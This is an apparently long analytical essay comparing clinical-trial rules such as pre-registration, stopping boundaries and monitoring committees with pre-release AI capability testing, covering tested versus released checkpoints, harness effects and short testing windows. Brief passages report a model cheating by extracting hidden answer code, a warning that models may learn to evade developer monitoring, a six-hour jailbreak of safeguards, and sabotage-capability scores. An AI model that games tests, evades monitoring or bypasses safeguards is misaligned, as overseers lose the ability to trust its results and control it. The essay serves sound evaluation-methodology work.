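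The trial stopped counting heart events on 10 February 2000 and went on counting stomach events for about another month. Three more patients had heart attacks after the February date, all of them on rofecoxib. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, recalculated the figures with those three included:

| Patients | Heart attacks as first reported (rofecoxib, naproxen) | Relative risk | With the three added | Relative risk |
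|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17, 4 | 4.25 | 20, 4 | 5.00 |
| No medical reason to take aspirin | 9, 4 | 2.25 | 12, 4 | 3.00 |

The second row mattered for sales because the article had suggested that the excess occurred only in patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts anyway. The editors called that conclusion misleading. But even with the extra cases, the estimate for the other patients was too imprecise to rule out no difference (95% interval 0.91 to 12.78).

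Merck answered that the three heart attacks came "after the pre-specified cut-off date", as CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported in 2006. If Merck was right, the case suggests that pre-specification is not enough, because the company followed a plan that gave the drug's benefit a month longer to appear than its harm. When the editors of the journal that published the trial returned to the case in 2006, they called the mismatch an untenable feature of the design and wrote that nobody had disclosed it to them. An AI developer would create the same mismatch if it closed its hacking tests a month before its software benchmarks.

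In the editors' figures, the heart attack rate among rofecoxib patients rose only slightly in the missing month, from 7.3 per 1,000 patient-years up to February to 7.8 afterwards. The 17 cases against four were already a serious warning, and the article's description of them probably did more damage than the omission of three more. An internal memo showed that at least two authors had known about those three four and a half months before publication. The FDA made them public in February 2001. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after finding that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke.

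### Trials that stop on a good day

Researchers sometimes stop a trial early because the treatment seems to work so well that it would be wrong to keep it from the comparison group. But they may be catching the effect at what *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* calls "a random high".

Montori and colleagues (2005) collected 143 trials that had stopped early for benefit. On average, the trials had recruited 63% of the planned patients, and half had stopped with 66 or fewer outcome events, according to a summary in *The orthopaedic trauma literature*. The median reported reduction in risk was 47%. Few treatments work that well, and the trials with the fewest events reported the biggest effects, as chance would produce. But this evidence is only suggestive, because trials of very effective drugs are also more likely to stop early.

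Bassler and colleagues (2010) dealt with that problem by comparing each stopped trial with completed trials of the same question. Following a plan they had published beforehand, they found systematic reviews on each question, checked that the trials had similar patients, treatments and outcomes, and pooled the completed trials separately. The comparison covered 91 stopped trials and 424 completed ones, on 63 questions. The pooled ratio of relative risks, for stopped trials relative to completed ones, was 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If a drug's relative risk were 0.80 in the completed trials, a 20% reduction, it would on average be 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57 in a stopped trial, a 43% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled completed trials showed no significant benefit. The exaggeration was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and a formal stopping rule made no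 clear difference.

The statisticians Goodman, Berry and Wittes objected that this comparison is lopsided. Taking the stopped trials out of a group removes its luckiest results, so the remaining completed trials tend to understate the effect. This accounts for some of the gap behind the figure of 0.71, though how much is uncertain. Nobody in the argument doubts that stopping early on a handful of events exaggerates the effect. Simulation avoids the dispute because the researcher sets the true effect, and Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*.

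### Registration before the first patient

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in 2004 that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolment after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until that September to register. Registrations increased quickly in response, with the total on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, rising from about 13,000 to about 23,000 between May and October 2005.

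In the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, Congress required registration for most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase. The Act allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, which is later than the journals' rule allows. Sponsors must also post a summary of results, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, whether or not anyone publishes an article. The journals could not require this. The FDA can impose fines of more than $10,000 a day on those who don't comply.

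Striking evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). The paper examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all the later ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so nearly half could have been reported as successes if researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results.

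The study can't show that registration caused the fall, because other things also changed around 2000. The authors discuss one of them, the shrinking supply of new heart drugs. They did rule out some other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, for example, and industry involvement would have made positive results more likely. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened only in February of that year, so most of them must have registered after enrolment had begun. They were registered before publication, but that is a weaker safeguard than registration before the first patient enrols. The 12 trials with a spare positive result are better evidence than the comparison of trials before and after 2000, because they show the opportunity for selection directly.

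### The analysis plan and a limit on early looks

A registry entry names the outcomes but leaves most of the analysis open. ICH E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, a 1998 guideline agreed by drug regulators and manufacturers in Europe, Japan and the United States, provides principles for the rest. It requires a protocol, written before the trial begins, that names a primary outcome, justifies the number of patients and sets out the main analysis. Statisticians may refine the detailed plan later, but only until someone reveals which patients received which treatment. Researchers must also schedule every interim analysis (a comparison of the groups before the trial ends) and describe the rule for stopping. They must explain why any unplanned interim analysis was necessary and who saw the results.

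Repeated looks raise the chance of a false positive, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and statisticians have worked out how much stricter each look has to be. They divide the difference between the groups by its standard error to get a number called z. A single test at the 5% level needs a z of 1.96. With five equally spaced looks and the same overall error rate, the trial may stop only if z reaches these values:

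| Look | Share of the data | Pocock (1977) | O'Brien–Fleming (1979) | Lan–DeMets (1983), O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 |

Pocock's boundary is equally strict at every look at the data. O'Brien and Fleming's makes early stopping very hard but leaves the final test almost as it would be without any earlier looks. Lan and DeMets allowed for committees that can't always meet on schedule. Under their method, researchers choose in advance how much of the 5% error rate they may use by each point in the trial. In the version shown, they have used 0.08 percentage points of the 5 when 40% of the data are in, 0.8 at 60% and 2.4 at 80%. A committee can then move a meeting and recalculate the boundary, provided it doesn't choose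 the date in response to the results.

The same boundaries would work for an AI test that grows in batches of 20 tasks. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a team wants to show that a model falls below it. A model exactly at the threshold would be expected to solve 12 of the first 20 tasks and 60 of 100. Under O'Brien–Fleming, the model must fall about ten tasks short of that expectation at whichever look the team stops:

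| Tasks completed | Most the model may solve, O'Brien–Fleming | Most the model may solve, Pocock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 60 | 26 | 26 |
| 80 | 38 | 37 |
| 100 | 50 | 48 |

Either rule keeps the chance of wrongly clearing such a model at roughly 2.5%. A team that ran all 100 tasks and looked once would also need a score of 50 or less, so the four early looks under O'Brien–Fleming barely tighten the final threshold.

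Boundaries control how often a trial stops by mistake, but they don't make the estimate accurate when it stops. In a drug trial large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the true effect in a single final test, the expected z at the first of five looks is 1.45. Pocock's rule stops the trial there only if the observed effect is at least 1.7 times the true one, and O'Brien–Fleming only if it is at least three times. O'Brien–Fleming protects readers mainly by stopping only about one trial in a thousand at that look, compared with one in six under Pocock.

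### Monitoring committees

A company's staff can be tempted to change a trial if they see its interim results, so large trials often give those results to an independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with trial experience. According to *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, members have to weigh the interests of patients now in the comparison group, the interests of future patients, the risk of publicising an exaggerated effect, and side effects that would appear only if the trial continued.

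The committee for the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol in heart attack survivors, used an O'Brien–Fleming stopping boundary with seven planned looks at the data. At the sixth, in 1981, z was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23. The trial stopped nine months early, when 7.2% of patients on the drug and 9.8% of those on placebo had died. In deciding to stop, members considered both the boundary and whether longer follow-up would teach doctors anything more.

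*ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006) contrasts two later trial stops. Merck ended a trial of rofecoxib against colon polyps after the trial's monitoring board found a significant rise in heart and circulation problems and recommended stopping. That finding led to the drug's withdrawal. The organisers of ADAPT, a trial of whether naproxen or celecoxib could prevent Alzheimer's disease, halted it in December 2004 amid alarm over this group of drugs, without following such a procedure. In Nissen's view, the early stop left data that nobody can reliably interpret, so an irregular stop can have this effect even when the motive is caution.

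### What researchers must report, and whether they do

The 2025 version of CONSORT, the standard checklist for articles about randomised trials, has 30 items. Researchers must say where readers can find the registration, protocol and statistical analysis plan, and must report and explain any important change made after the trial began. They must also explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, and if the trial ended early, say why. Under the accompanying guidance, they should also report how many interim looks at the data there were, what prompted them, and whether they were planned before anyone saw the data.

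Many trial reports did not follow earlier versions of the checklist. Montori reviewed 143 trials that had been stopped early, and 94% of the reports left out at least one basic fact, such as the planned sample size or whether a stopping rule had informed the decision to stop.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines. The team compared the outcomes in each article with those in the pre-trial protocol or registry entry, and counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change. Of 67 trials, 58 still had discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

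The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Some editors disagreed with the standard itself. The *New England Journal* replied that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and the *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching is acceptable if the main results don't change. This objection has some merit, because one missing secondary outcome out of 12 may not matter to any patient. But readers can't tell which omissions are harmless without seeing them listed, and an earlier review found that primary outcomes differed from the plan in a median of 31% of trials.

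The legal duty to post results has worked somewhat better. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that sponsors had reported results for 41% of 4,209 American trials within the one-year deadline and for 64% at any point. The FDA had not fined any sponsor for failing to comply.

Even so, registration changed what outsiders can find out. The COMPare team could check a trial in one to seven hours because it had a dated plan to compare against. Readers of CLASS had to wait for the FDA to release its files.

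### Proposals for AI tests

Computer scientists have borrowed parts of this system. Van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed preregistration for research on language software in 2021, and Hofman and colleagues proposed it for predictive models two years later. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), take clinical trials as one model for testing AI. They emphasise testing in stages before release and monitoring afterwards, so that reports of failures in use can improve the next round of pre-release tests. A company could test in stages without fixing its plan in advance, and so could still choose its stopping point freely.

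*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, from June 2026, comes closest to covering the choices that affect a capability score. Its template for experiments on how AI agents behave has researchers name the exact model version and fix the sampling settings, the limits on length and time, and the number of retries in advance. This matters because prompts, models, settings, retries and scoring methods can be combined into thousands of plausible versions of one experiment, and a paper typically reports only one. Developers face the same choices when they test for dangerous capabilities, and they could immediately adopt a retry limit, which is also a simple stopping rule.

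*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with an outside authority, and cites drug trials as a precedent. The main aim is to stop people from starting restricted research by accident, but a register may also leave bad actors with fewer excuses. If registration is compulsory, a forbidden project means that either the authority misjudged the plan or someone evaded the register, which is itself a flagrant violation. The proposal is about restricting research, and it concedes that a research project's effects are hard to predict. A test plan is easier to judge in advance because the authority only has to check that it is specific.

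### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In both clinical trials and AI evaluations, people who stop when they like the result bias it toward what they hoped to find. A drug company hopes for a large benefit and an AI developer usually hopes for a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, so stopping early makes drugs look more effective and models look less dangerous than they are. Stopping boundaries set in advance work against either bias.

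The stopping rules used in clinical trials deal only with chance. A drug trial that stops at 60% of its patients gives a noisier estimate of the same effect, whereas an AI team that stops improving its harness at 60% of the planned time underestimates what the model can do.

A better medical comparison is the non-inferiority trial, in which a company tries to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. Careless work tends to blur real differences between treatments, which hurts the sponsor of an ordinary trial but, as ICH E9 warns, helps the sponsor of a non-inferiority trial. Regulators therefore want evidence that the trial could have detected a difference if there had been one. AI testers could offer similar evidence by running the same harness, for the same number of days, on an older model whose best score is already known. If they got well below that score, their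 low result for the new model would be weak evidence of low capability.

AI tests also lack the ethical reason that drug trials have for stopping early. Nobody in an AI test is receiving the worse treatment, so finishing the planned work takes money and time but harms no patient. The exception is a test that has already found a dangerous ability, because the developer should act on that result at once. Drug trials make a similar exception, in that monitoring committees commonly accept weaker evidence for harm than for benefit.

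Medical rules allow for the kind of surprise that worries developers. Researchers can amend a protocol while the trial is running, but they must record the date and the reason, and the COMPare team counted declared changes as proper reporting. Blinding is harder for developers to copy. Trial staff can refine an analysis without knowing which patients took the drug, but people trying to get a model to succeed have to watch whether it succeeds, at least on practice tasks.

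The most serious difference is that a drug stays the same during a trial, while a model in development keeps changing. Patients in the fifteenth month of CLASS took the same capsules as patients in the first. If a manufacturer changes a pill's formulation, it can often measure the drug in volunteers' blood to show that the new version delivers the same dose. No comparably simple measurement shows that two checkpoints are equally dangerous. A plan that specifies one checkpoint may be out of date within two weeks, and a plan that specifies only "the release candidate" lets the developer decide which version that is.

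CLASS took 18 months, while METR had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5, which is too short for a committee that meets twice a year. But the short schedule also helps, because a plan that has to last two or three weeks is much less likely to become outdated than one that has to last two years. An AI test is also far easier to repeat. Nobody could put 8,000 patients through CLASS again to settle the argument about the later months, but a developer that keeps the tested checkpoint and the original plan can let someone else rerun the whole test and, if the two scores differ, look for the reason.

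## Do the versions tested differ from the versions released?

Since late 2024, developers and outside testers have repeatedly tested a slightly older version than the one customers received. They have rarely published a second score for the released version, which would show whether the difference mattered. Rerunning a test on the saved older checkpoint can confirm the original score, but it can't show what the released model would have scored. The few available pairs of scores suggest that late training changes results by a few points, while changes in which questions the model refuses can have a much larger effect.

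### The o1 results

When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, some of its published scores were worse than those of o1-preview, the early version already on sale. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or shortened its thinking time. Roon attributed the lower scores to OpenAI's use of an earlier checkpoint in its Preparedness tests, which check for dangerous capabilities. In exchanges that thezvi collected, Roon said the released model was better than the preview "in every meaningful way" and that he wasn't sure why OpenAI had not explained this more clearly.

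OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a low risk for hacking and autonomy, based on Preparedness tests of a model that nobody outside the company could use. thezvi was unsure which versions had produced some of the other results in the card. He assumed that METR had tested the final model, but couldn't tell which one the outside red-teamers had compared with GPT-4o. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released model, and two days later he had no substantive answer.

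OpenAI's defence was that the base model was the same and later training had been "incremental". This is reasonable for a multiple-choice test, where the model mainly needs to know the answer, but much weaker for a test in which the model works as an agent, where one malformed command can end an attempt. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks and 42 of its 60 failures (70%) are spurious. If better instruction-following turns half of those 42 into successes, the score rises from 40% to 61%.

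None of this shows that o1 was dangerous. Thezvi thought OpenAI might have rated o1 too low in some areas, but even he would have been surprised to find it at the High level. He worried more that the same mistakes could hide the fact that a later model had reached High.

### Which version the testers had

OpenAI fixed the main fault within months by testing the launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini in a final round of automated tests, after earlier rounds on intermediate checkpoints (OpenAI, 2025). Outside testers received both early checkpoints and launch candidates, but METR did its 15 days of work on earlier checkpoints.

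Some evaluations were run on versions that preceded the final model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that all its evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint". xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives results for the final model unless it notes otherwise, but the outside testers had an early snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the versions given to two outside groups as "near-final" and "representative". For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave different versions to different testers. SecureBio had two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, which OpenAI acknowledges "differ slightly from the deployed model".

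Access was better for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship of summer 2026. METR had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without refusal training. SecureBio had seen several other checkpoints, but its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the launch candidate. OpenAI then updated the model for ChatGPT, and the hacking tests in its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) used near-final checkpoints.

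| Model | Tester | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | OpenAI | Earlier checkpoint for the Preparedness tests |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoints |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | OpenAI | Intermediate checkpoints, then launch candidates |
| GPT-5 Pro, August 2025 | OpenAI | Mostly the standard GPT-5 reasoning model |
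| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | xAI | Near-final checkpoint |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Irregular, Apollo Research | Near-final, "representative" versions |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Unnamed outside testers | Early snapshot |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | xAI | Final model unless stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | CAISI, UK AISI | "Representative" launch checkpoint, plus one with fewer refusals |
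| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Apollo Research | "Representative" checkpoint of the final model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first release, 2026 | METR | Final checkpoint, plus one without refusal training |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first release, 2026 | SecureBio | Launch candidate, plus one without refusal training |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI | Near-final checkpoint for hacking tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Anthropic | Final snapshot, but an earlier one for several biology tests |
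| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Observations from 47 days before release |

As with Anthropic's biology snapshot, readers can't check whether the tested checkpoints were "representative" without scores for both versions. OpenAI does give a reason for the August update, which is that it added no new training designed to improve hacking between the tested checkpoints and the final models. That makes a large jump in hacking knowledge unlikely, but OpenAI could have said the same of o1, whose scores depended on something more general than knowledge of any one subject.

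Safeguards can also change after testing. UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final setup because the version it was given had a configuration fault. OpenAI reports that its other red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the final setup blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had found. UK AISI therefore has no published retest of its jailbreak against the final setup.

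In the AI self-improvement section of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI named the wrong model when it concluded that GPT-5.4 Thinking falls short of the High level. The scores below that sentence are for GPT-5.5, so the sentence is almost certainly left over from the previous card.

### Results carried over from a sibling model

Sometimes a developer doesn't test the released model in some area and relies instead on results from a closely related model. GPT-5 Pro was the standard GPT-5 reasoning model with a setting that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI considered the standard model's safety results "strong proxies" and did not rerun those tests on GPT-5 Pro. It did test GPT-5 Pro on biology, because the standard model was already near the High capability level in that area and parallel reasoning can raise scores.

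OpenAI (2026) kept this approach for GPT-5.5 Pro and ran separate tests where it thought the setting could matter. Three of them show how good the proxy was:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| General biochemistry | 31.0% | 32.3% | 39.3% |
| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins | 12.8% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Picking out the protein that binds | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

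On biochemistry, the Pro setting added 6.9 points, about five times what standard GPT-5.5 had gained over its predecessor. Using the standard score as a proxy for Pro would have missed most of the improvement. That omission would not have changed OpenAI's decision, because the company had said beforehand that it would investigate a jump of 30 points, and the total gain was 8.3.

OpenAI skipped some tests on two other related models. It gives no results outside biology for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-sciences model trained further from GPT-5.5, because it considers the two models comparable in other areas. It also did not rerun the tests of AI self-improvement on the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, because that version had done about as well as the July version on several general tests of intelligence. General tests are relevant evidence, but OpenAI did not say how large a gain on them would have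 led it to rerun the self-improvement tests.

xAI borrows results without putting it that way. It sells Grok 4.20 in a single-agent and a multi-agent mode, but tested for dangerous capabilities only in the single-agent one. Several agents working together may do better at long hacking tasks, much as parallel reasoning helped GPT-5.5 Pro with biochemistry. xAI gives no reason for leaving the multi-agent mode out.

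### When the model improves

Measuring how much a model improved after its test requires scores for both versions on the same questions, with the same harness and treatment of refusals. The closest available case is GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio, a set of 96 open biology questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. SecureBio scored the later of its two pre-release checkpoints at 53.2% ± 0.6 points. Its three biologists also talked with the earlier checkpoint, but SecureBio published no benchmark scores for it, so the two can't be compared.

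In its next report, SecureBio gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, about six points higher than the checkpoint's score in April. SecureBio does not say in its summary whether the higher GPT-5.5 score comes from the deployed model, or whether it counted refusals the same way as in April.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two scores. An error of 0.6 points is too small to include variation from the choice of 96 questions, so it presumably covers only variation between repeated runs. That is the right error for this comparison because both versions were given the same questions. If the second score is equally precise, the difference is about seven times its standard error.

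Refusals could explain part of the six-point gap, since the pre-release checkpoint refused 4.9% of the questions. If SecureBio counted those as wrong, leaving them out would raise the score to about 56%, and counting them all as right would raise it to 58%. Refusals could account for most of the gap only if the model would have answered nearly all of those questions correctly. Otherwise, some of the gap probably came from later training or different test settings.

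The difference was enough to change whether GPT-5.5 ranked above GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, so GPT-5.5 looked slightly weaker than its predecessor in April, but at 59% it would be slightly stronger. SecureBio's main warning would have been the same, because it ranked even the pre-release checkpoint above all the human experts.

### When the model answers differently

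The largest differences between versions come from refusals. On OpenAI's long questions about making biological weapons, the versions of o3 and o4-mini without refusal training scored above 20% in every category, while the launch candidates consistently refused to answer any question about operational planning. The gap was wider for GPT-5.6 Sol when SecureBio asked it to design genetic sequences that get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The launch candidate refused outright, while the version without refusal training set a new record and found a known but inconvenient method that got past one commercial screening system on most attempts.

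Those pairs show how well the refusals work, but not that one version is more able than the other. The usual correction, removing refused answers from the score, doesn't always reveal a model's ability. On one planning task, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint SecureBio tested stated a refusal in every run, then offered a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the criteria for the original task. The correction would discard every run, even though the model had given much of the answer.

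The way a checkpoint formats its answers can matter nearly as much. In the protein-binding test in the table above, the model sees five candidate proteins and has to identify which bind to a target. Exactly one always does, but the model isn't told this. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in four attempts on only 0.4% of the problems. If the grader requires the model to name only the correct protein, naming one protein at random would succeed 20% of the time, and at least once in four attempts 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the time. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 50%. Under that grading rule, a later checkpoint that started giving a single answer could cross the threshold without any improvement in its biology.

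Cheating can change results even more. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Although METR tested the right checkpoint, a small change in how often the model cheated could have changed the result more than several months of progress would.

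### When the difference is only noise

GPT-5.4 has two scores on CyScenarioBench, a set of 11 long hacking scenarios written by the security company Irregular. The near-final checkpoint averaged 11% in OpenAI's March card. In the GPT-5.5 card a month later, OpenAI gives GPT-5.4 an average of 9% without specifying the version. It solved five scenarios in both cards. If Irregular ran each scenario ten times, each average would have a standard error of up to 2.9 points, so the two-point difference could be due to chance.

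Pass-or-fail scoring is even noisier. OpenAI's cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into, counts a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will pass 56% of the time. In the scenario called Firewall Evasion, GPT-5.3-Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 passed and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Each scenario is worth seven or eight points of the total, so luck on one scenario could look like a real change between checkpoints.

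UK AISI's hardest short hacking tasks are also unlikely to reveal a difference between two checkpoints a few weeks apart. Within five attempts, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them (±12.9 points) and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% (±19.8 points), which matches 19 and 15 successes on 21 tasks. If the two results were independent, the margin on their difference would be about 24 points, which is larger than the 19-point gap between these two generations of model.

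Some scores can't be compared because they aren't fully labelled. Apollo Research measures how well a model can carry out sabotage when told to. In March, OpenAI reported a mean of 0.56 for GPT-5.4 and a score of 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, without saying whether the second figure was also a mean. In April, it reported that GPT-5.5 had improved on earlier models with a mean of 0.67, compared with at most 0.61 for the earlier checkpoints it mentioned. The 0.88 may be a best-of-ten score, like the 0.74 OpenAI also gives for GPT-5.4. If it is a mean, GPT-5.5 was not an improvement on GPT-5.3-Codex.

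### How large a difference would matter

A difference between the tested and released versions matters to the safety decision if it is larger than the gap between the reported score and the threshold. A developer can rely on the old result if the measured difference plus its margin of error is smaller than that gap. If the difference minus its margin of error is larger than the gap, the released model has crossed the threshold. Between these two cases, it is unclear whether the model has crossed it.

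The margin depends on the number of questions and attempts. Suppose the questions vary in difficulty as in Miller's earlier example and both checkpoints find the same ones hard. The 95% margin on the difference between their scores is then 1.96 × √(1/(3nk)), for n questions with k attempts at each. For the four tests OpenAI uses to judge the High level in biology, the margins would be:

| Test | Questions | Margin with one attempt each | Margin with ten attempts each |
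|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 60 | 15 points | 5 points |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 11 points | 3 points |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 9 points | 3 points |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 6 points | 2 points |

The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% on published protocols, ten points below the threshold of 54%. If OpenAI wanted to apply that result to a later checkpoint, one attempt at each question would not be enough. The margin of error would be 11 points, so even an identical score would not show that the later checkpoint was below the threshold. With ten attempts, OpenAI could apply the result if the later checkpoint scored up to about six points higher. OpenAI already treats the model as High in biology, so this score would not change its classification.

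The difference between versions could matter more for one of the tests for the Critical level, in which a model predicts how well altered virus shells will package their contents. The July version of Sol scored 0.529, below the threshold of 0.600. OpenAI did not run this test on the August version because two of the three Critical tests had already come in below their thresholds, and under its majority rule the third result could not have changed the decision. The result would still have shown whether the August version had closed the gap of 0.071. That gap is about as large as the differences found for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio and between GPT-5.5 and its Pro setting on biochemistry, but those are different tests, so they show only that a change of this size is plausible.

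Reports seldom provide the numbers needed for such a calculation. Among the OpenAI and xAI models discussed here, a reader can compare a named pre-release checkpoint's score with a later score on the same capability test in two cases, GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio and GPT-5.4 on CyScenarioBench. In both, the reader has to combine two reports and can't be sure that the later score belongs to the released model.

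OpenAI probably has many more pairs of scores from different versions of the same model. It tested o3 both during training and at launch, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and "may vary slightly" from those in earlier cards. If OpenAI printed the old and new scores side by side, with the date of each snapshot, readers could see how large the differences are.

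## How much do more time and effort raise the score?

In the few cases where readers can compare a model's scores from before and after its last weeks of training, the scores differ by a few points. A change of harness can make a much larger difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with what the benchmark's operator calls a provider adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI advertised the higher score. The lower one came at maximum reasoning effort, so more thinking time would probably not have closed the gap.

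Solving puzzles is not dangerous, but testers who ran a hacking test with only the weaker harness could underestimate a model's ability by just as much. The few published reports that give scores for several levels of effort show large gains for some models and none for others.

### How long evaluators have had

Developers and evaluators have published how long outsiders could use some models before release. miclchen collected most of the figures below from system cards and evaluators' reports, and advises readers who need verified information to check the originals. The periods for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 come from METR's own summaries.

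| Model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
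| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

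The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. METR's longest access before a launch was to GPT-5. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the launch, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August. No other entry could have met the European Code's example of 20 business days.

Some of these figures count days of access and others count days of work, which can be fewer. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Anthropic described the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

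Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because its experiments would have taken too long to develop. A short testing window can therefore leave a question with no result, and readers may overlook a missing result more easily than a low score.

METR wrote that its work on o3 had taken "only three weeks". After testing Mythos 5, it said a more confident assessment "would require more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer". More time alone would not resolve every question, however. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that future models might behave better only because they had learned to evade the developer's monitoring. It said nobody could rule this out in an ordinary pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the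 company's internal systems.

Evaluators can also keep testing a model after its launch. METR published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after OpenAI released the model. Later testing can show how much the early tests missed, though it can't inform the release decision.

### What a larger budget adds

Testers can limit an agent's work by time, money or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The clearest published measurement comes from UK AISI, which raised the token budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million and found that performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

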